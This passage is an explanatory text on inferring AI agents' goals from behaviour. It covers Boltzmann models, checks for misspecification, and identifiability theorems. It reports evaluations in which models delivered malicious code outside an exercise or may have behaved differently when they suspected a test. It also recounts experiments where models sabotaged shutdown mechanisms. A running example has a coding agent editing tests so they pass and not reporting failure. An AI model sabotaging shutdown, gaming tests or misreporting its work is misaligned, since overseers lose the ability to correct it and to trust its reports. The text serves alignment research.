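In a wider test of 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. Treating these rates as measures of the models' goals would repeat two mistakes described for the coding agent. GPT-5.5 mostly said it stopped because of practical obstacles, so its zero may reflect a lack of ability or options. The newer Claude models more often wrote that they might be in a test of alignment, so their low rates may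 show how they behave when they think someone is checking. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to training.

### Resisting shutdown

Another dispute was about how models had understood their instructions. In 2025, the research organisation Palisade Research gave language models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer they were working on would shut down before they had finished. The instructions asked them to allow the shutdown. Some models interfered with the shutdown mechanism and kept working, and many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation.

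In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a different explanation, that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions were ambiguous. The models were told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction had priority. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main task. When they told the models that allowing the shutdown had priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini stopped resisting.

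The competing explanations predict different things under two changes to the situation.

| Explanation | If the instructions put shutdown first | If the task is already finished |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to keep running | Resists | Resists |
| Wants to finish the task above all | Resists | Complies |
| Unsure which instruction has priority | Complies | Complies |

The results with clearer instructions are therefore strong evidence against either goal in its strong form, at least for those three models in that environment. They do not rule out a weaker preference for staying on that only a clear order could outweigh. At β = 1, a model that values staying on at one unit and obeying a clear order at eight will resist in about one run in 1,100, so a few hundred runs would probably include no resistance. The original behaviour could still cause harm, because people often give instructions that leave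 priorities unstated.

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade then tested more models and more wordings in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). The clarity of the instructions again made a difference, but some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism even when told not to interfere with it, in one case 97% of the time. Such an instruction is hard to misread, so ambiguity cannot fully explain every model's behaviour.

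That still does not make self-preservation the best remaining candidate. Shutdown also ended the task in these experiments, so a model that cared only about the remaining problems had the same reason to prevent it. Resistance did depend on how strongly the wording evoked self-preservation, which should not matter to a model that wanted only to finish its task. But a model that had learned from fiction how a threatened machine behaves might react to such wording without wanting to survive. The models were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it came from the user. Neither a wish to keep running nor one to finish the problems predicts that difference, so an analyst who considered only those two goals would have to treat it as noise.

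## Detecting a wrong model and repairing it

When behaviour fits none of the goals under consideration, as in the shutdown experiments, an analyst can dismiss the mismatch as noise or suspect that the model of behaviour is missing something. Five checks help to decide between these explanations, and it makes sense to run them roughly in order of effort, starting with the easiest. The first four need only records of past behaviour, while the last needs new runs of the agent.

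### Simulating behaviour from the fitted model

In a *posterior predictive check*, the analyst fits the model, uses it to simulate many records, and compares them with the real one. If some feature of the real record is rare in the simulated ones, the model is probably wrong. The earlier example was a check of this kind, since random choice had only a 1.7% chance of never reporting failure in ten episodes.

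The check can only find faults in the features that the analyst compares. The coding agent with a habit fixed five bugs and edited five tests, and from this record the analyst, assuming β = 1, was 97% confident of the proxy goal. Simulated agents with the proxy goal also fix bugs and edit tests about equally often, and 52% of them never report failure in ten sessions. Because these totals match the record, the check does not reject the wrongly inferred goal. But if five of the sessions were in an old project and five in a new one, all five edits might have been in the same project. The fitted model treats sessions as interchangeable, so it would produce that pattern in only 0.8% of records with five edits.

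How well a model appears to predict behaviour also depends on which actions the analyst counts. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) tested predictions of how people play Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The researchers knew the goal, but a Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing in any of three kitchens. Most of those actions were standing still, and a model with no information about the goal seemed very accurate mainly because it predicted this. When the researchers excluded standing still, the Boltzmann model did better, though still worse than the best alternatives.

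A failed check does not show what to change, and *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that it may give limited guidance on how to build a better model. For example, if the edits all come from one project, something in that project may trigger a habit in the agent, but the project's bugs may also be harder, or its documentation may have misled the agent about the tests.

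### Errors that lean one way

Boltzmann noise makes worse errors rarer. An agent with the intended goal prefers an honest report to an edited test, so at any β of 0 or more it should report failure at least as often as it edits. Five edits and no reports do not fit this pattern. If such an agent made five errors, the chance that all of them were edits would be about 3% at β = 0 and 0.14% at β = 1. An analyst who looked only at the number of errors would lower β and miss this mismatch.

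Repeating the same suboptimal choice is another sign that the model is wrong. In an example from Laidlaw and Dragan, a person can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the goal is known, the Boltzmann model treats each day's choice as independent and still predicts route B on the fifth day. Because A is not the best route, the model assigns it a probability of at most 1/2 each day, so the probability of taking it four days in a row is at most 1/16.

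### Results that change between tasks

If the model is right, the analyst should infer the same goal and roughly the same β from similar tasks. In the earlier calibration example, the coding agent fixed 91 bugs, reported failure eight times and edited one test, which gave a β of about 2.4. Suppose that on 100 harder bugs it fixes 50, reports failure on 46 and edits a test on four. The average value of its actions falls to 1.46 and the fitted β to about 0.75, as if the agent had become careless.

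But an agent with a β of 0.75 would edit about 13 tests and report failure only 28 times. The record fits an agent whose β is still 2.4 but who could not fix 45 of the bugs, and so had to choose between reporting and editing. The mistake was in the choice set, and lowering β only hid it. With β at 0.75 and a fix wrongly included in the choice set, one edit on a bug the agent could not fix raises the probability of the proxy goal from 5% to 15%. With the right choice set and a β of 2.4, the same edit raises it to 39%.

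The inferred goal can also change between tasks. If the agent seems to want working software in one project and passing tests in another, its goal may depend on something the analyst has not recorded, or the model of its errors may be wrong in one of the projects.

### Varying the assumptions

A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the calculation under other plausible assumptions to see how much the result depends on them. The table shows one for a single edited test and a 5% prior on the proxy goal. It varies β, whether the agent could fix the bug, and the chance that the agent wrongly believed the test was faulty.

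| Could the agent fix the bug? | Chance of a false belief | Probability of proxy goal, β = 1 | Probability of proxy goal, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 21% | 92% |
| Yes | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| No | 0 | 15% | 53% |
| No | 10% | 13% | 28% |

The edit raises the probability of the proxy goal in every case, but the conclusion that the agent probably has that goal holds only if β is high and there is no chance that the agent had a false belief. If the analyst has good evidence for a high β, the next step is to investigate what the agent believed.

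An analyst should vary the assumptions together. Allowing for a false belief lowers the probability by only four points at β = 1 but can lower it by 58 points at β = 3, so an analyst who tested only β = 1 would think that beliefs hardly matter. A sensitivity analysis also covers only the errors the analyst has thought of. The table leaves out habits, so agreement across all its rows would not rule out a habit.

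### Changing one feature of the situation

When several explanations remain, the analyst needs a situation where they predict different behaviour. Suppose the coding agent keeps editing tests on one kind of bug. The analyst could tell it that the test is correct, or give it the ability to fix the bug, for example by pointing out the faulty line. The table shows how often the agent would edit the test under each explanation at β = 3. In every row except the third, the agent could already fix the bug.

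| Explanation | Original task | Told that the test is correct | Able to fix the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy goal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Intended goal, believes the test is faulty | 49% | 0.2% | 49% |
| Intended goal, can only edit the test or delete the test file | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Intended goal, habit in every session | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Intended goal, random slips | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

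The agent's behaviour on the original task cannot distinguish the proxy goal from the false belief, but its behaviour after the message can. If the agent makes no edits in ten sessions after receiving the message, the odds favour the false belief by about 1,000 to 1. If it keeps editing in half of them, the odds favour the proxy goal by about 17 billion to 1, assuming the message was certain to correct a false belief. The replays of the Mythos 5 incident showed that this assumption is risky. If there is a 20% chance that the message failed in all ten sessions, the odds drop to about 6 to 1.

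The message may also stop the agent from editing the test file without correcting a belief. It draws attention to the file, and an agent that wants the tests to pass might stop editing because it thinks someone is watching. The analyst can check this by giving other copies of the agent an equally prominent but irrelevant message, such as the date the test was last changed. If those copies also stop editing, the response to the original message is not evidence that the agent held a false belief.

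Pointing out the faulty line also makes the fix less work, so an agent that wants green tests with as little effort as possible would edit less often. But if fixing became as easy as editing, that agent would still edit about half the time, whereas one that had merely lacked the ability would almost stop. The analyst should write down such predictions before running the test, since it is easy to find a reason afterwards why a favoured explanation allowed for the result.

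### Learning the bias from data

If the checks point to a bias of unknown form, the analyst can try to learn it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. With a model that has only random noise, the analyst cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish late. Assuming the wrong bias can be just as misleading. An analyst who assumes that the student overvalues immediate rewards may conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

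The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how an agent turns rewards into actions, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the agent's behaviour. Their simulated agents moved around 14 × 14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal, and five had biases: naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, short-sightedness, and over- or underconfidence about where a move would lead. Each of these six also had a noisy version.

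One method learned the bias from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Another, which had no known rewards, began with a network that imitated an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 examples. The researchers measured the share of the best achievable reward that a planner would collect if it acted on the inferred reward.

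| Method | Average over 12 agents | Optimal agent | Noisy, naive hyperbolic discounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.3% | 52.8% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent | 79.7% | 73.9% | 77.3% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 98.5% |
| Network that learns without known rewards | 86.4% | 88.5% | 75.8% |
| Exact planner that assumes no bias | 71.9% | 98.1% | 47.7% |

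On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong model. But the exact planner did much better on the optimal agent, because a neural network plans only approximately. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support this for the six agents without noise. The exact planner beat learning from known rewards on all of them, even though it ignored the biases that five of them had. It did worse on five of the six noisy agents, often by a wide margin.

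The experiments involved no real people. Both learning methods also assume that an agent has the same bias in every task, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people probably use different shortcuts for different tasks. The coding agent, too, may have a habit in one kind of project that it lacks in another. The method that did best on average also needs tasks with known goals, as calibrating β does.

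### Letting errors persist

Another repair keeps the exponential but applies it to whole *policies*, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. Laidlaw and Dragan call the result the Boltzmann policy distribution:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of the policy)

The agent draws a policy once and keeps to it, so its past mistakes help predict its next ones. If the agent has taken route A for four days, the model predicts that it will take route A again.

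Applying the formula to whole policies handles the case where ten edits have a single cause. Suppose that an agent with the intended goal has a 9% chance of settling on a policy of always editing the test, and an agent with the proxy goal has a 47% chance. Ten edits then give the same likelihood ratio as one, 5.2 in favour of the proxy goal, and the probability of the proxy goal is 21%. Under the ordinary formula at β = 1, the ten edits multiplied the odds by 14.5 million. The drawback is that β now describes how policies vary between agents, so the analyst cannot estimate it from one agent's record, however long, and needs other agents whose goals are known.

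There are far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained one network to generate them and a second to predict a player's next action from earlier ones. The second network was trained on 50,000 simulated games. In recorded Overcooked games of about three minutes, it predicted people's actions nearly as well as a model trained on other people's games. The method needed no human data in advance, but it had to be given the reward.

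They leave inferring rewards to future work, but argue that it will be impossible to infer the correct reward with a model that cannot explain behaviour even when the reward is known. This claim is too strong, because Bayes' rule only requires the true goal to fit the behaviour better than other goals do. Ramachandran and Amir's method recovered rewards fairly well from agents that did not follow the method's model of errors.

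### Separating bad plans from bad execution

A single β also lumps together choosing a poor plan and carrying out a good plan badly. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, use a separate β for each:

P(behaviour | goal) = Σ P(plan | goal) × P(behaviour | plan)

The sum runs over possible plans. A plan is more probable if there are many efficient ways to carry it out, and the behaviour is more probable if it carries out the plan efficiently. The researchers set β by hand to 0.5 for planning and 1.0 for execution.

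Separating noise in planning from slips in execution makes the details of an action useful as evidence. Suppose the coding agent has a β of 3 for planning, but accidentally damages the test in 5% of attempted fixes. If the analyst counts any damaged test as an edit, one edit raises the probability of the proxy goal to 36%, compared with 92% when slips are impossible. But random damage seldom makes a failing test pass. If only one accident in 100 did so, an edit that made the test pass would raise the probability to 90%.

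Zandonati and colleagues used their method to teach robots from one to three demonstrations. A model that processes images and text proposes goals as short programs, and a planner scores how rational the demonstration would be under each goal. In simulated tasks about where to move objects, the robot succeeded in new scenes 59% of the time after three demonstrations, compared with 22% without the scoring. On a real robot arm, the method identified the intended task in three of four cases, while the alternatives identified none.

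These results show that scoring goals by rationality helps, but not that two values of β work better than one, because the researchers did not compare them. The method also gives zero probability to any goal that the demonstrator never achieved. If someone holds a mug over a coaster and then puts it down elsewhere, the robot cannot infer that they were trying to use the coaster. This makes the method unsuitable for investigating failures. If a coding agent tried to fix a bug and failed, the method would rule out fixing the bug as the agent's goal.

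### Routines instead of goals

The analyst can also describe the behaviour as a routine instead of inferring goals. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), Jha, Huang and colleagues have a language model write up to 30 short programs that might have produced the observed actions, then weight the programs using Bayes' rule. Each program's predicted action gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share the remaining ε.

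For a coding agent that has edited ten tests in a row, one such program is "if a test fails, edit it". With ε = 0.05, this program gives the ten edits a probability of 0.60. The proxy goal gives them a probability of about 0.0005 at β = 1, because an agent with that goal should fix the bug as often as it edits the test. The program therefore fits about 1,200 times better, although its prior probability may be lower.

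Jha and colleagues tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid with coloured blocks, using ten scripts such as patrolling the walls or carrying green blocks to a corner. They also asked ten people to act out the scripts. Given 20 steps of behaviour, the method predicted the next several actions with 52% accuracy for the scripted agents and 33% for the people. An inverse-planning method that infers beliefs and goals was 20% and 16% accurate. In a household simulator with language models doing chores, accuracy on the next action was 54% for the tested method and 5% for inverse planning.

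This is weak evidence that modelling routines works better than inferring goals in general. With six possible actions, random guessing would be right 17% of the time, so inverse planning barely worked on the grid. It scored zero with two of the three language models tested. The people were also following scripts, which suits a method that looks for routines. Human observers still predicted goal-directed tasks better than the programs did. In the household simulator, forcing the programs into a strict routine lowered accuracy from 54% to 44% with the best-performing language model.

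The method predicts actions but does not identify goals, so the analyst must still interpret the programs. Some of the ten scripts pursued a goal explicitly by searching for the shortest path to a block. A program that tries different ways to make tests pass until one works would also describe the proxy goal.

### When a flexible model hides a goal

All of these repairs allow for more kinds of error, which helps the model fit but also gives the analyst more ways to dismiss a real goal as error. Shah and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained the network and the rewards together without starting from an optimal agent. For the optimal agent, accuracy at predicting actions in new grids rose from 64% to 72%, but the share of reward recovered fell from 88.5% to 2.6%. The share was 2.6% for all 12 agents, which suggests that the network accounted for the behaviour by itself and the inferred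 rewards contained almost no information.

A more flexible β carries the same risk. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the single β with one that varies by situation, so the model can represent an agent that is careful in some situations and careless in others. But if nothing restricts how β varies, it can fall to 0 wherever the agent edits tests, and those edits then provide no evidence about the agent's goal.

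What an analyst can infer from the record of five fixes and five edits depends heavily on whether they are willing to assume a bias. Suppose the agent may have a habit of editing tests, that the habit is equally likely under both goals, and that it could operate in any share of sessions from none to all. When the habit is not operating, the agent follows the Boltzmann formula at β = 1.

| Prior probability of a habit | Probability of the proxy goal |
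|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 100% | 12% |

The lower figures avoid wrongly attributing the proxy goal to an agent that has the intended goal and a habit, but they hide the proxy goal if the agent does have it. An analyst who assumes a habit learns almost nothing from the edits, because a habit of the right strength explains any number of them. The remaining evidence comes from how the agent divides its other sessions between fixes and reports. An agent with the proxy goal reports failure in 12% of those sessions, and one with the intended goal does so in 27%.

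Because that difference is small, the analyst would need about 165 ordinary sessions on average to become 95% confident that the agent has a real proxy goal. The devaluation test, in which the analyst restores the original test file before every check, is much faster. Ten such sessions without an edit would favour the proxy goal by about 850 to 1 over a habit that operates in half of sessions.

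## What theory guarantees about inferred goals

Mathematicians have studied how much behaviour an analyst can attribute to habit or another bias rather than to goals, and what the analyst can still infer if the assumed model of behaviour is slightly wrong.

### One behaviour, many goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure that turns any reward function into behaviour. The Boltzmann formula with a given β is one planner, and others have biases or habits built in. The analyst sees only the behaviour that the planner and reward function produce together.

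Suppose the coding agent edits the test in every session. At least three descriptions fit its behaviour perfectly.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action | 1 for an edit, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the worst action | −1 for an edit, 0 for anything else |
| Always edits, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

The same construction works for any behaviour. Every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the behaviour. More data cannot help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, including tests such as restoring the original test file before every check. An analyst who draws conclusions from that test is assuming that the agent's planner makes it give up an action once the action no longer brings about what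 the agent wants.

The three descriptions predict the same behaviour while the agent stays the same, but different behaviour if it changes. An agent that wanted working software but had a habit of editing tests would start fixing bugs if developers trained the habit away. An agent that valued the edits themselves would be editing tests to get what it wanted, so there would be no habit to train away.

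The choice also matters to anyone acting on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to an assistant that cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever the assistant does, under some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right description

When explanations fit equally well, people usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

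1. A planner and reward that fit the behaviour contain a recipe for it, because applying the planner to the reward produces the behaviour. Their shortest program therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a program for the behaviour into any of the three descriptions in the table, so none of them is much longer than that program.
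3. All three are therefore about as short as any description that fits, including the true one.

Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little code. If an agent wants working software and plans well, a description in which it wants broken software and plans against that goal is about as simple as the true one.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true description is a single character, so the proofs assume a language in which basic steps, such as finding the largest of several numbers, take little code. Descriptions that are "about as short" as each other can also differ in length enough to matter. If each extra bit of code halves a description's prior probability, a difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000, and not necessarily in favour of the true description.

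Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not rule out the artificial descriptions. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three in the table, but one could then divide the possible situations into two groups and use a different artificial description for each.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true description of a person is much longer than the artificial ones, because it has to separate mistakes from preferences, which they think requires information that the behaviour does not contain. People disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a puzzle about gambles, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The claim about length is a conjecture, but the main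 conclusion does not depend on it. Even if the true description were as short as possible, the artificial ones would be about as short, so a preference for simpler descriptions would not single out the true one.

### Breaking the tie

An analyst can choose among explanations that fit the behaviour equally well by making assumptions about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, so they must share such assumptions. The Boltzmann formula with a positive β is one such assumption. It rules out an agent that seeks the worst outcome and one that ignores its goal. Without an assumption of this kind, Shah and colleagues' network inferred almost worthless rewards.

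The analyst's conclusion is then no more certain than the assumption. Suppose the analyst considers a goal and its opposite equally likely, and is 99% sure that the agent seeks the best outcome rather than the worst, whichever goal it has. The probability the analyst assigns to the right goal cannot exceed 99%, however much behaviour the analyst sees.

Tasks with known goals provide evidence for such assumptions. An agent that sought the worst outcome would fail at these tasks, and one that ignored its goal would behave the same way when the goal changed. But this evidence has the same limits as calibrating β. The planner may differ between tasks, and an AI system may not have adopted the goal it was given.

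Evidence from inside the agent can help too. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been playing very confidently. Only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat her. Alice calls, so both players show their cards and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and have calculated that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds that pair.

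Each version of Alice can be written as a short program. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who reads the program can tell which goal Alice has, if the variable names are accurate. Brains and neural networks have no such labels, so an analyst must first work out what each part represents. The same difficulty arose with the probes that decoded a language model's map of a grid.

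### How accurate the model has to be

The goal an analyst infers depends on how close the assumed planner is to the real one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) considers an analyst who picks the reward that makes the observed actions most probable under the assumed planner. The paper measures the assumed planner's error by the *KL divergence*, the average over the agent's real choices of log(true probability / assumed probability), which is 0 if the assumed planner is exactly right.

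The first result is negative and applies to agents that choose from a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible agent for which the model's error stays within that limit in every situation and for every reward. Even so, the squared error in the reward inferred for that agent is more than half the largest possible.

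In one example, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1. It prefers numbers near 0 if its reward parameter θ is near 0, and numbers near 1 if θ is near 1. The real agent has θ near 0 but greatly overvalues a tiny interval next to 1, which it chooses from a billion times as often as the Boltzmann formula predicts. If the interval is a trillionth of the range, the agent chooses from it about six times in 10,000, and the KL divergence is only about 0.01. An analyst who sees a single choice from that interval will infer that θ is close to 1.

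Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the agent's bias has to fall on exactly the actions that the analyst happens to see. Their positive result is about the average error over the data the agent would produce:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The divergence is averaged over the situations the agent visits, and the model only has to be accurate for the agent's true reward. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error.

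The constant c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. As the reward parameter varies, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards at a rate of at least c everywhere. An action that becomes less likely as the parameter rises therefore can't become more likely again as it rises further, and there is no range of parameter values over which the predicted behaviour barely changes.

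With unlimited data, the bound follows from a short argument. The inferred reward gives the observed behaviour the highest average log-probability the assumed model can achieve. At the true reward, that average is lower by at least c/2 times the squared error, because of strong log-concavity. This gap is at most the KL divergence, which measures how far the assumed model at the true reward falls short of perfect prediction. The published proof for finite data is less secure, because one step treats an average at the inferred reward as a KL divergence, although the data come from an agent with the true reward.

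The bound is weaker for agents that rarely make mistakes, because their choices give little information about how much better the best option is. For a choice between two options at β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better option. If the options differ by at most two units, c is 0.105, and a divergence of 0.01 allows an error of up to 0.44 units in the inferred difference. If they can differ by up to five units, c falls to 0.0066 and the possible error rises to 1.7 units.

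Strong log-concavity can fail even in simple worlds. Hong and colleagues describe a 3 × 3 grid in which going up from the centre is best if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. An analyst who sees the agent go up could infer either a low or a high reward. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward fits the data best, which they admit is a strong assumption.

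### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested whether the reward error stays small in practice. In three 8 × 4 grids, a simulated person could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or take a longer, more dangerous route to a goal worth 3. The analyst had to infer the goal's value. The person either underestimated the 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction or discounted the future too heavily. In both cases, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred value.

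The divergence is provably at most proportional to the error in the person's beliefs about the grid. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the constant of proportionality is 75,000. An error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities would therefore allow a divergence of up to 750, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything useful.

They also used Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game from Reddy and colleagues' study, where the unknown was the position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways, and others had not finished learning to fly. The reward error again rose with the model error, and small model errors did not cause large reward errors.

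For the last test, the researchers trained a program to imitate ten people playing the game. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then moved the analyst's model in steps from near-optimal play towards the imitation, and the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

These results are encouraging, but every test had only one unknown number. The tests also improved the model in an unusually direct way, by mixing in more and more of the correct answer. In practice, an analyst might correct one bias and leave another that used to offset it.

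A small average error can also greatly distort a conclusion drawn from a single incident. Suppose an honest coding agent follows the Boltzmann model with a β of 3, except that a habit makes it edit the test in 1% of sessions. The KL divergence from the plain Boltzmann model is only 0.01, but the agent's total chance of editing the test is 1.2%, about five times as high as an analyst using the plain model assumes. One edit should raise the probability of the proxy goal from 5% to 68%, but the analyst calculates 92%.

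### Which errors the Boltzmann model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which modelling errors are harmless when the analyst has unlimited data. They call a model robust to an error if every reward the analyst could infer despite the error is equivalent to the true one. The same must hold when there is no error, and the agent's behaviour must always be possible under the model.

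An inferred reward can be equivalent to the true reward in two senses. In the weaker sense, the two have the same optimal policies. In the stronger sense, they rank all policies in the same order. For example, a reward of 2 for a fix, 1 for an edit and 0 for an honest report has the same optimal policy as the intended goal when the agent can fix the bug. But it ranks edits above honest reports, and the intended goal ranks them below, so an agent maximizing this reward would make an edit instead of an honest report when it can't fix the bug.

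Under the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model works for any kind of agent that, in every situation and for every reward, takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often, even if the agent's mistakes don't follow the exponential formula. Under the stronger standard, β is the only part of the model that can be wrong, because a wrong β only rescales the reward.

Suppose an agent with the intended goal fixes the bug in 60% of sessions, edits the test in 30% and reports failure in 10%. At β = 1, the analyst correctly infers that the agent values fixing the bug most. But the analyst also infers that the agent values editing the test log 3 (about 1.1) more than reporting failure, when it actually values editing 1 less. If the agent edited the test more often than it fixed the bug, the analyst would also get the best action wrong.

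A maximum-causal-entropy agent can fail the weaker standard too. The cautious traveller in the earlier example took the connecting route only 46% of the time, although it had the higher Q-value. An analyst who assumes the Boltzmann model would infer that the direct train was better.

A model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no error under either standard. If the coding agent fixes, reports and edits at least once each, an analyst who assumes it never makes mistakes must conclude that it considers all three actions equally good. The Boltzmann model is more tolerant because it also uses how often the agent takes each action, so a few mistakes don't hide which action the agent prefers.

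### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even with a perfect model of behaviour, the analyst cannot identify a single reward function. In their paper on partial identifiability, Skalse and Abate prove that, given the correct β, data from a Boltzmann-rational agent leave exactly two kinds of ambiguity about the reward function.

*Potential shaping* moves reward between earlier and later steps. It assigns a number Φ to each situation and changes the reward to

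R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The other ambiguity arises when an action can have several outcomes. The analyst can raise the reward for some outcomes and lower it for others without affecting behaviour, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same.

Neither ambiguity changes how the reward ranks policies in the environment where the analyst observed the agent. So if the behaviour model is right and the environment stays the same, the inferred reward is as good as the true one for choosing between policies. This isn't guaranteed if the environment changes.

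Suppose a reviewer notices half of all edited tests, and a coding agent cannot tell in advance which ones. An agent that doesn't care about the reviewer values every edit at 0. A second agent, which cares only about whether the reviewer notices, values a noticed edit at −4 and an unnoticed one at 4, for an average of 0. At β = 1, both agents edit the test in 9% of sessions. If the reviewer then starts noticing only one edit in ten and the agents know it, the first agent still edits in 9% of sessions. The second now values an edit at 3.2 on average, more than a fix, so it edits in 71%.

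Data from more than one environment can reduce the ambiguity, as Skalse and Abate note, citing earlier work by Haoyang Cao and colleagues. An analyst who knows the values of a fix and a report, and observes the agent at both rates of review, can use the two average values of an edit to calculate how much the agent values a noticed edit and an unnoticed one. The ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains, because the analyst must still assume a planner.

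### Small errors, opposite goals

The same ambiguities make inference sensitive to wrong assumptions about the discount factor or the environment. In their paper on quantified sensitivity, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They calculate it after removing the effects of reward scale, potential shaping and redistribution between outcomes.

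Any error in the discount factor or in the assumed probabilities of an action's outcomes, however small, can provably lead to a distance of about 0.5 or more. This holds for the Boltzmann, maximum-causal-entropy and optimal models, and for any other model whose predictions do not change under the corresponding ambiguity.

For example, suppose the coding agent can tidy up a project before its next task, for a reward of −37 now and 40 one step later. Leaving the project alone is worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.95, tidying is worth −37 + 0.95 × 40 = 1, so at β = 1 the agent tidies 73% of the time. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 could explain this behaviour with a reward of 37 now and −40 later, because 37 − 0.9 × 40 is also 1. The analyst would then conclude that the agent enjoys tidying and dislikes the result, when the opposite is true.

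An analyst who prefers small numbers would be more likely to infer a reward of 1 for tidying and 0 for the result. That inferred goal is still wrong, because the agent doesn't enjoy tidying, but the error is much less extreme.

Skalse and Abate also show that an arbitrarily small difference between the assumed and real behaviour can make the inferred ranking almost the opposite of the true one. This can happen when an agent is nearly indifferent. If two options differ by 0.01 units and β is 1, the agent chooses the better one 50.25% of the time. An analyst would need about 160,000 choices to distinguish this from an even split, and a tiny bias could reverse the apparent preference. With utilities on a fixed scale, such a mistake does little harm. But a very noisy agent with a strong preference behaves the same way, and then the mistake could be serious.

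### How both sets of results can be true

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of behaviour lead to better inferences. Skalse and Abate, whose theorems address a different question, conclude that even mild errors in such models can be disastrous.

| | Hong and colleagues' positive result | Skalse and Abate's negative results |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | A family in which one reward fits best | Any reward for any combination of situation, action and outcome |
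| Measure of error | Squared distance between reward parameters | Difference in how the rewards rank policies |
| Standard | Average error over the agent's data | One bad case is enough |

The tidying example illustrates both. When both the cost and the gain were unknown, the wrong discount factor let the analyst infer the opposite goal. But if the analyst knows that tidying costs 37, only the gain is unknown, and solving −37 + 0.9 × gain = 1 gives 42.2 instead of 40, an error of less than 6%.

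Each measure of error has drawbacks. Skalse and Abate object to squared distance because doubling a reward can create a large distance without changing any preference, while two rewards with tiny values can be close together and rank everything in opposite orders. Their own measure ignores the size of a preference, so reversing a trivial preference between two options counts as much as reversing an important one.

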